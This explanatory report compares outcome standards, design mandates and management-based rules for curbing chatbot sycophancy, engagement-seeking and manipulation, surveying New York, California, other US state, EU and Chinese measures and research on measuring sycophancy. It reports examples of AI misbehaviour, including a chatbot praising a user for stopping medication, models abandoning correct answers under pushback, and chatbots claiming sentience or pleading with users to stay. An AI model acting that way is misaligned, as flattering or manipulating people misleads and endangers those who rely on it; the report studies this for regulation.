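# Outcome Standards and Design Mandates for Limiting Manipulative AI Behavior

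## What are outcome standards and design mandates, and what AI behavior are they meant to limit?

Outcome standards and design mandates are two ways of writing a safety rule. An outcome standard, or performance standard, sets a result to achieve and leaves the method to the company. A design mandate requires or bans a particular feature, whatever the result. Regulators of cars, buildings and factories have chosen between the two for decades. Legislators now face the same choice over chatbots that flatter their users, foster dependence or prolong conversations for profit, and those in New York and California have already passed laws.

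One example of the behavior comes from April 2025, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), some Reddit users comparing the chatbot's replies reported that it applauded people who said they had stopped taking their medication. In one reply, it told the user "I am so proud of you" and honored their journey. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

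A legislator who wants fewer such replies could cap them with an outcome standard. For example, the standard might allow no more than 1% of the chatbot's replies to praise a dangerous decision that testers describe to it. The legislator could instead use a design mandate to ban a feature that seems to contribute to the problem, such as training the chatbot on users' thumbs-up clicks. A third option is a management-based rule, which would require OpenAI to assess the risk that its chatbot flatters people into harm, plan against that risk, document the work and open the documents to an auditor, without prescribing a result or a feature.

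### Sycophancy, engagement optimization and manipulation

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user when that is not warranted. The main difficulty is deciding what is warranted, since agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the context called for a correction, a caveat or some resistance, so a grader has to judge the user's claim before judging the reply.

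The word "sycophancy" comes from human relations, and part of its meaning does not apply to chatbots. A human flatterer wants something, perhaps a promotion. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a chatbot's excess agreement comes from its training data, its training objective and its makers' design choices. They distinguish informational sycophancy (about facts), cognitive sycophancy (about the user's judgments) and affective sycophancy (about feelings). The medication reply affirmed both a judgment and a feeling, and it contained no factual statement that a fact-checker could mark wrong.

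Engagement optimization is training or designing a system to increase how long or how often people use it. It is a company practice, whereas sycophancy is a pattern in what the system writes. Meta describes its own practice in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta judged each version by two measures from week-long experiments on real users. Engagement breadth is roughly how regularly people used the chatbot during the week, and engagement depth is the amount of use among people who used it at all. The strongest versions raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%.

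Manipulation is harder to define. A workable definition is influence that works by exploiting a weakness in someone's judgment, such as vanity, loneliness or guilt, instead of giving that person reasons to weigh. In everyday use, the word also implies intent. Du and colleagues hold that AI systems have no intentions or conscious goals. If they are right, a statute must either require intent on the company's part or define manipulation by technique or effect.

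Sycophancy, manipulation and engagement-seeking often occur separately. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologizes and switches to India when the user doubts it. That is sycophancy, but it is hardly manipulation, and it gives users no reason to stay longer. When Meta's AI characters began sending images unprompted, engagement breadth rose by a further 2.1%. Other changes contributed to the rise, but none of it required flattery. A chatbot that pleads with a user not to log off is manipulating them without agreeing with anything.

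*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found a similar pattern among very heavy users. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and a person already attached to a chatbot may both talk romantically and talk longer. Still, a cap on unwarranted praise would not limit claims of sentience.

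### How training on human approval produces sycophancy

Developers build a chatbot by first training a language model on a lot of text and on examples of good replies. Next, they show people pairs of replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores replies by how much people would like them. Then they adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

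Flattery can enter through the raters' choices. If raters lean toward the reply that takes the user's side, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and the final stage can then make agreement far more common than the raters' lean would suggest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out formally. In the idealized case, the trained chatbot gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

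$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization. Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing replies score alike, and all correcting replies do too, the gap between their scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. At $\beta = 1$ the trained chatbot agrees 60% of the time. At $\beta = 5$ it agrees 88% of the time.

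The same formula can also reduce sycophancy, because more optimization produces more corrections where the reward model scores them higher. The overall effect therefore depends on how often agreement scores higher. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistake to questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a chatbot produce several candidate replies and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

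The suspicion that chatbots learned flattery from human raters goes back some years. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset of human preferences and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose, although truthfulness helped too. More recent evidence suggests that raters play a smaller part. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded replies in three preference datasets and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where agreement was appropriate. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly negative in another. A weak average preference for agreement can still produce strong amplification on particular prompts,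 because the formula applies to each prompt separately. But these results do not fit well with the simple explanation that chatbots learned to flatter because people like it.

The same team found two other routes to inappropriate agreement. The first is through the instructions developers give to language models that act as graders in place of people, which can favor agreement. A small model trained with instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness or social harmony showed about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than one trained with instructions that played those values down, though the team had picked values likely to have this effect. The second route bypasses training, so a rule about training methods would not cover it. When the researchers placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 finished models.

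### What product metrics add

A company can use measurements of its own users both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. OpenAI did both with its GPT-4o update. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test (a randomized comparison of two versions) seemed to like it, so the company released it.

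Optimizing for retention, the rate at which users come back, can have much the same effect as optimizing for clicks of that kind, which record approval. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot named Ash. They trained a model to predict how users behave after a given reply, and used it to choose among candidate replies in simulated dialogues that continued 1,500 real ones. Choosing replies only for how likely the user was to agree with the chatbot produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that came from using a full mix of signals. Choosing directly for predicted return visits produced less than half of the full mix's gain.

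A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to reward something close to sycophancy, even if nobody there intends to flatter them. Slingshot treated the agreement-only version as a failure to catch before release, and gave its users a more balanced version. No one yet knows how much the agreement-only version would affect real people.

### The types of rule

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), written after a workshop of regulators and scholars, distinguishes performance standards from design standards. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) adds rules that direct companies to do their own planning toward a public goal.

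A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is an outcome standard because the police measure the result and drivers can meet it however they like. A law that every truck must carry a speed governor, a device that keeps the engine from pushing the truck past a set speed, is a design mandate. The owner of a truck without a governor breaks that law even if the truck never exceeds the speed limit. A management-based rule would require the trucking company to find out why its drivers speed, draw up a plan, train the drivers and keep records for an inspector. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) propose management-based rules for AI because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic for the technology.

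Few real rules are purely performance standards or purely design standards. A law requiring that a truck be incapable of exceeding 65 miles per hour, by any means the maker chooses, sets a result but in practice leaves little choice except some kind of speed governor. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe performance and design standards as the two ends of a spectrum, along which rules differ in how much discretion the company keeps. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, quote an American court's observation that requiring that drivers can see in the dark is not very different from requiring that cars have lights. One of them often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." They place management-based rules outside this spectrum because such rules govern a company's process.

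Lawmakers can also combine design mandates with outcome standards. American rail regulators require passenger cars to have a crash-absorbing design and set how much of the impact the cars must absorb in tests. Some design mandates include an equivalency clause, which lets a company leave out the required feature if it can show that another method works just as well.

Montgomery and colleagues say an outcome standard has a requirement, a criterion and a compliance test. In the chatbot example, the requirement is that the chatbot not praise dangerous decisions, and the criterion is the 1% ceiling. The test consists of the conversations that the testers run and the person or program that grades the replies.

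### Where in the chain a rule can attach

Harm from a flattering chatbot is the last of several steps, and legislators can write a rule for any of them. The company chooses a training objective, which shapes the chatbot's replies. The replies change what users believe, feel and do, including how long they stay. Over weeks or months, those changes may add up to lasting harm. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists reported harms that include financial loss, medical harm, emotional dependence and delusional thinking.

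| Link | In the medication example | A rule that could attach there |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | OpenAI rewards replies that earn a thumbs-up | A ban on training with clicks or time spent |
| Replies | ChatGPT praises the user for stopping medication | A cap on praise for dangerous decisions |
| Effect on the user | The user may feel surer of the decision and come back for more | A limit on how far use may raise a score for dependence |
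| Lasting harm | The untreated illness may return | Liability for injuries |

Whether a rule looks like an outcome standard depends partly on the goal against which it is judged. A speed limit regulates an outcome, speed, but for someone who wants to reduce road deaths, it restricts the means. Similarly, a cap on praise lets the company choose its training methods but commits everyone to treating praise as the thing to reduce.

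Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead observe that a rule close to the final objective leaves companies more freedom than one aimed at a narrower, intermediate goal. To set a good threshold for an intermediate goal, regulators also need to know how it affects the final objective. Regulators who limit emissions need to know how a given amount of pollution affects health, and regulators who limit praise would need to know how much dependence or bad judgment a given rate of praise causes.

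Anyone who measures one link out of concern for a later one is relying on a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the rule is meant to control. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target, because they find ways to improve the number without serving its purpose. This happened with the twelfth version of Meta's character model. One of Meta's reward models scored the new version's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, against 50 to 65% for successful versions, but the depth of real use fell by 2.9%. Meta wanted real use to rise, so it had a strong reason to notice and correct the mistake. A company that only has to pass a regulator's test may have less reason to do so. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road.

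## What do the laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 require?

### New York: banned features, defined by outputs

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It forbids companies to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. The law's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), identifies most of these features by the chatbot's replies, although the word "features" makes the ban sound like a design mandate. A feature is usually something an engineer can find and remove, such as a push notification.

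The text lists twelve categories of "design features", and eight of them begin with the words "generate outputs". One covers any feature that, "at any point" during an interaction, generates outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Others cover replies that suggest the chatbot is alive or has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, or encourage a child to keep the conversations secret.

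The law is written as a design mandate, but it works partly like an outcome standard that allows no flattery. A chatbot has no flattery component that a company could remove. Flattery can come from raters' choices, instructions to AI graders, a reward for thumbs-up clicks or a profile of the user, and it becomes visible only in the replies. To comply, a company has to adjust some combination of these until the flattering replies stop, and the law lets the company choose the combination.

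The law is an incomplete outcome standard, though. Of the three parts that Montgomery and colleagues list, it has a requirement (no flattery), and the words "at any point" suggest a criterion (none at all), but it has no compliance test. It does not define flattery or sycophancy, or say who should grade the replies or how many conversations to examine. The attorney general may write regulations to supply some of these details.

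A limit of zero is hard to meet for a system whose replies vary by chance. If a chatbot sent a million replies a day to minors in New York and only one in 100,000 were flattering, it would still send ten flattering replies a day. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so if each flattering reply counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 a day. The law does not specify whether violations are counted by reply, user or feature.

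A court could also read the law more narrowly. The ban applies to features that generate flattery, so a judge might require the attorney general to identify something in the design that produces it, such as an instruction telling the chatbot to compliment the user. One stray compliment from a model trained to avoid them would then not be enough to prove a violation. This narrower reading would make the law closer to a design mandate, while the broader one would make it an outcome standard in effect. No court has chosen between them because the law is not yet in force.

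The missing definition matters most for ordinary praise. If a chatbot tells a 12-year-old "well done" for a good essay, the praise is warranted and therefore not sycophantic, but New York's text has no qualifier such as "excessive" or "unwarranted" that would clearly exclude it. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, questions where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might make its chatbot cold toward children, which would satisfy the law whether it covers all praise or only unwarranted praise.

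One of the twelve categories is a full design mandate. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if the chatbot acquired it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. An engineer can comply by switching off a memory system, and a tester can check compliance by telling the chatbot something personal and asking about it the next day. The rule may also reduce sycophancy, since a chatbot without memory has less information for building the kind of user profile that made models more agreeable in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests.

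Another category lets the attorney general add, by regulation, design features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. New York can therefore start with a broad ban on outputs and later move toward a list of specific features, as regulators learn which ones matter.

#### Who gets the protection

The ban covers minors and any user whose age the company has not checked. To offer any of the twelve features, a company must use an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. It cannot rely on the user's own declaration. It must offer at least two methods, one of which either does not require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

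A company can therefore comply either by removing the features for everyone or by checking ages and keeping the features for adults. If it checks ages, this law still allows its chatbot to flatter adults, and a company whose adult users come back more often when the chatbot agrees with them has a reason to choose this option.

The law also covers more than apps sold as companions. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts customer service bots and research or technical assistants only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a general chatbot such as ChatGPT appears to be covered.

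New York's 2025 law on AI companions remains in force alongside the new one. According to WSHU (2025), a public radio station, the older law requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts in users, refer those users to a crisis center, and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day. The reminder is a design mandate, and a chatbot that displays it on schedule could still flatter users between reminders without breaking that law.

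### California: from reminders to reasonable measures

California began with a similar rule, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a company must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and it may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. SB 243 does not limit sycophancy.

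In the same year the legislature passed a much stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. This is an unusual outcome standard because a company could have violated it even if its chatbot never did any of these things.

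That test is hard for a language model to pass. Models can produce an enormous range of text, and determined users often get around their safeguards, so a developer who looked hard enough could probably foresee some path to almost any listed behavior. Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that its restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. He promised to work on another bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

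That bill was SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind AB 1064, had joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, but dropped it after other advocates argued that the ordinary legislative process was better. Legislators borrowed from the measure's framework. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* records the final votes as 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly.

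*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its new duties begin on July 1. It also repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, including the reminder every three hours, and sets no later date for the repeal. California therefore appears to go without the old rules for six months before most of the new ones begin.

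#### What happened to "excessively sycophantic"

The June 2026 version of SB 1119 defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement. A reply was "excessively sycophantic" if it did so to an extent likely to subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Companies would have needed measures that prevented such replies.

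The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, dropped both definitions. It instead requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child.

The change made the rule apply at an earlier point between training and harm, to what the chatbot says rather than its effect on the user. To enforce the June definition, a prosecutor would have had to connect the chatbot's validation to engagement and then to an effect on the user's autonomy. Both connections are difficult to show from a transcript. Under the enacted wording, a grader can read the conversation and assess whether the praise was disproportionate, but must still judge the context, including the quality of the child's essay.

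The enacted wording also doesn't cover agreement without praise. If a chatbot calmly agreed with a teenager's decision to stop taking medication, without praising it, the reply could be sycophantic and dangerous. The flattery clause would not cover that conversation, though the company's duty to assess and reduce the risk of physical harm might.

Legislators also removed other outcome-based language. One draft of the bill imposed a duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. That duty, the closest the bill came to a standard for harm itself, does not appear in the law.

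#### What SB 1119 requires

The enacted law combines all the types of rule. Its management-based part requires a company to assess risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarize how the company evaluated four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must also cite the public benchmarks and research the company consulted and, if the company used only public benchmarks, explain why it ran no other evaluations. The company must then take and document reasonable steps against the risks it found.

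A company therefore chooses its own measurements. Flattery is not one of the four harms, so a company could apparently complete the assessment without counting flattering replies. The law also does not set a score that a chatbot must reach.

The design mandates are much more specific. By default, a child may use a chatbot for no more than one hour per session and all of the company's chatbots for no more than two hours a day combined. Push notifications and the chatbot's memory of previous conversations are also off by default. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. It is easy to check whether a company has installed time limits and reminders, though their effect on dependence has to be studied empirically.

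The memory rule has an exception that resembles an equivalency clause. For users aged 16 and 17, a company may provide memory by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its other safety measures. The law gives limits on long conversations as an example. A company that uses the exception must therefore show that its controls work, which is harder than showing that memory is off by default.

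The list of behaviors that a company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent comes between these parts and has fourteen entries. Besides disproportionate flattery, they include discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Several address engagement-seeking more directly than the flattery clause does. For example, a chatbot that pleads with a child not to leave would fall under the entry on breaks, even if it never flattered the child.

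Each entry names a result, but the company only has to make a reasonable effort toward it. The provision is weaker than an outcome standard in one respect, since a company can comply and still have a chatbot that sometimes flatters children. It is also more flexible than a design mandate, since it does not specify the measures. Whether an effort is reasonable will probably depend on what other companies do and what the company knew, and expectations can rise as methods improve.

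#### Audits and penalties

SB 1119 requires a company to have its first independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before its chatbot becomes public, whichever is later. The company must then have an audit every two years, and an extra one before any modification that its own assessment shows to be riskier. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

An auditor must report whether the company "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law, and must describe how the company tested whether its safeguards work. The auditor does not have to run new tests on the chatbot. Such an audit could catch a company that ignored its own policy against flattery, but it could easily miss that a policy the company followed did not reduce flattery.

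The public will learn little from the audits. Companies send the attorney general a summary and post a shorter one on their websites. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. The June version would have required annual audits, sent every full report to the attorney general, and given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data, which might have helped them find out which safeguards worked.

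Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Unlike New York's law, SB 1119 also lets families sue, but only if the child suffered actual harm.

### Connecticut, Colorado and the other states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI system and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

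Most of the laws also require extra protection for minors, typically through "reasonable measures" like California's. These measures often address techniques for prolonging use, such as offering points or rewards, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. A ban on points is easy for a company to interpret because points are a feature that someone chose to build into the app, whereas emotional manipulation has to be recognized in the conversation.

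Connecticut took the approach that Newsom had rejected. Its law forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions, and Tobey and colleagues note that the list is broader than other states'.

If a chatbot told a 15-year-old that it was proud of him for giving up his medication, the states would treat the reply differently. In New York, the reply may itself be the violation. In Connecticut, if the behavior is on the state's list, the reply would prove that the chatbot is capable of it, and the remaining question would be whether the company could have foreseen this. In California, the reply would prompt an inquiry into the company's precautions, and a company with good ones might not be liable. Connecticut's test might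 also apply to a chatbot that has not yet hurt anyone, if testers or researchers had already published a reliable way to produce the behavior.

Colorado's law requires companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages, whereas most states impose their extra duties only when a company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor. The state's attorney general released draft rules on August 11, 2026. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age estimation techniques to satisfy both Colorado's and California's requirements, so companies would not need to build two systems. Colorado also restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, including doctors, dietitians and lawyers.

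Only a few provisions refer to scientific measurement. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, and Oregon requires companies to draw on clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing such thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Tobey and colleagues describe no comparable requirement for measuring sycophancy or dependence.

### The European Union: one law and two proposals

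Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The ban applies only when the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a larger company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

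This is a different kind of hybrid from New York's. A regulator has to establish what technique the system used, how it changed the user's behavior, and what harm was likely to follow. Most flattery would not meet all three requirements, because it does not lead anyone into a seriously harmful decision. Praising a patient for stopping medication might meet the last two, since it could change what the patient does and endanger their health.

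The word "purposefully" creates a further difficulty. OpenAI did not intend to make GPT-4o praise dangerous decisions, so its lawyer could argue that nobody chose a manipulative technique on purpose. A regulator might answer that the company chose to reward thumbs-up clicks and could see the results. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities avoids part of this dispute because it does not require a purposefully manipulative technique.

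The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, added two proposals in the autumn of 2026, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that would create legal duties. Neither is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, still have to agree on them and can change them.

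The KIDS Act deals with children's safety online. Its most relevant wording for chatbots concerns features "likely to create emotional dependencies". Like New York's law, it regulates features, but it identifies them by their probable effect on the child rather than by what the chatbot says, as New York's does. Applying it would require evidence that a given feature, such as telling a child that the chatbot missed them, tends to make children dependent.

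#### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which each country had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this change as a legal precondition for enforcing some consumer law at EU level. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread violations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

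Article 10 of the proposal contains a general ban and a blacklist. The general ban would forbid businesses to design or run online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. Existing EU law has a similar ban for online platforms only, but the new one would cover every business with an online interface. The blacklist names deceptive designs that would always be illegal, so a regulator would not have to prove that they had misled anyone. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported ten such designs in a version that leaked two days before the proposal's publication.

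The two parts make up for each other's weaknesses. The blacklist is a set of design mandates and gives companies certainty, but it covers only tricks that regulators already know. The general ban is closer to an outcome standard and can apply to new tricks, but each one requires an argument about whether the ban applies. The Commission could add designs to the blacklist without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that power and would extend it to the whole list of banned commercial practices, online or not.

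It is less clear how well these provisions fit a chatbot's conversation. They concern interfaces, and the typical example is a misleading button. A flattering sentence appears inside an interface, but the model generates it for each user, and nobody at the company designed it. A court would have to decide whether training a model to please people counts as manipulatively designing or operating an interface.

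The proposal's ban on distorting "economic behavior" could cover engagement optimization even when the user buys nothing. Sibony and colleagues note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of consumer choice that the law protects. A free chatbot that manipulates a lonely user into talking for another hour could therefore violate the ban.

The proposal would address addictive features partly by requiring platforms to give users the right to turn them off, according to *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026). This design mandate is weaker than California's defaults for children, which apply unless a parent changes them. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users.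 People who have become dependent on a feature may be the least likely to turn it off.

An off switch also assumes that the feature can be separated from the rest of the product. A company can easily add one for notifications or autoplay videos. Sycophancy that comes from training is part of the model, so the company would need to give the model different instructions, or switch to a second model, when a user chose the less flattering setting. Legislators could require that, but they would need a way to check that the setting actually reduced flattery.

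Article 29 would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the proposal's rules on digital fairness. A company that provided the off switch but hid it behind six menus, or had the chatbot plead with users who tried to reach it, could break Article 29 even though it met the literal requirement. Such a clause makes it harder to comply with a design mandate in name only, but the evasion still has to be detected.

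If Parliament and the Council adopt the act, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, which is a short time for companies to redesign every affected interface in the EU.

### China: intervention when users become dependent

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures in December 2025 for AI services that simulate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Unlike the American laws, they would require companies to monitor users by assessing their emotions and degree of dependence. Companies would also have to intervene when someone showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction.

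The draft also includes a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, which is a design mandate, and security assessments for services above a certain size, which are management-based. Another provision would forbid companies to design services with the goal of replacing human relationships, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. A regulator could look for evidence of such a goal in internal documents, such as a product team's targets, but a company could still produce a chatbot that people find hard to leave even if its documents show no such goal.

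The duty to intervene depends on an outcome, users' dependence, but the draft does not cap how many users may become dependent. To notice dependence, the company has to observe people's emotional lives closely, which creates privacy risks. The draft's details could change before it binds anyone, as California's definition of sycophancy did.

### How the measures compare

The facts a regulator would have to prove to show a violation are a better guide to a law's type than the law's label.

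| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Type of rule | What a regulator would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Design mandate, plus a required crisis protocol | The reminder or the protocol is missing |
| New York S9051B | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Hybrid: a design mandate in form, mostly an outcome standard in practice | The chatbot has a feature that flatters minors, or users of unchecked age |
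| California SB 243 | In force; SB 1119 repeals its special rules for minors | Design mandate, plus a required crisis protocol | A notice or the protocol is missing |
| California AB 1064 | Vetoed in 2025 | Outcome standard based on capability | The company could foresee that the chatbot was capable of a listed harm |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Law; most duties begin July 1, 2027 | Management-based rule, design mandates and a duty of reasonable effort | The company skipped an assessment or a default setting, or took too little care to prevent a listed behavior |
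| Connecticut's companion law | Law; takes effect in 2027 | Outcome standard based on capability | The company could foresee that the chatbot was capable of a listed harm |
| Colorado's companion law | Law; takes effect in 2027, with draft rules from August 2026 | Design mandates and duties of reasonable effort | A disclosure, crisis protocol or adequate age check is missing |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Hybrid of banned techniques and outcomes | A manipulative technique, or the exploitation of a vulnerability, distorted behavior and made significant harm likely |
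| EU KIDS Act, on emotional dependence | Proposal | Design mandate defined by a likely effect | The feature is likely to make children dependent |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Design mandates, plus a general ban defined by a likely effect | The interface uses a blacklisted design, lacks an off switch or is likely to manipulate |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Draft published December 2025 | Management-based rule, design mandates and a duty to intervene | The company omitted a reminder or assessment, or failed to respond to a dependent user |

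## Can sycophancy be measured in what a chatbot says?

Researchers can usually tell which of two chatbots is more sycophantic. Measuring what share of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic is much harder, because the figure depends on the prompts, the definition and the grader. A law that limits flattering replies, as New York's does, requires such a figure.

### How researchers build a test

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a chatbot praises dangerous decisions. Testers would collect several hundred messages in which users describe such decisions and send each one to the chatbot. A person or a second language model would grade every reply against written instructions. The testers would then compare the share of sycophantic replies with the share when people answer the same messages, the share from an older version of the chatbot, or a limit set by a rule.

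Small choices at any of these steps can change the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method) in which a script objects to a model's answer and records whether the model gives way. Some objections named a different answer, and others only expressed doubt. When the researchers added a named answer to those that only expressed doubt, the share of replies that matched the user's assertion rose by 14 to 50 percentage points. When they moved an instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question, one model gave way 19 points more often and another 8 points less often. These were small open models, and larger ones may react less, but the position of one sentence could favor one company over another.

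The measured rate of sycophancy also depends on how many replies testers collect per prompt. A chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random. If testers switch the randomness off, they get only the most likely reply, and a model that is sycophantic in 20% of its replies to a prompt would score 0%. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 20 replies to each prompt.

### How often chatbots affirm users, compared with people

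Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used human answers as the baseline. The team, from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was wrong. The team used only posts whose authors had lost the vote.
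- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

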